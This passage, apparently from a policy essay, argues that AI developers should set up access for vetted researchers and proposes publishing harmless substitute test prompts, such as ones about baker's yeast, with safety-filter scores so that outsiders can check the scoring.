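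An AI developer should therefore set up access for vetted researchers, with enough places for them, before it has a dangerous detail to share. The confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would start with at most five papers per conference, and its members would come only from universities and government AI institutes, so independent researchers could not join. For them, the developer could publish harmless substitutes for its secret test prompts, such as questions about growing baker's yeast instead of a pathogen, along with the filter's score for each substitute. These researchers could then check whether the scoring was consistent and report mistakes without seeing anything dangerous.
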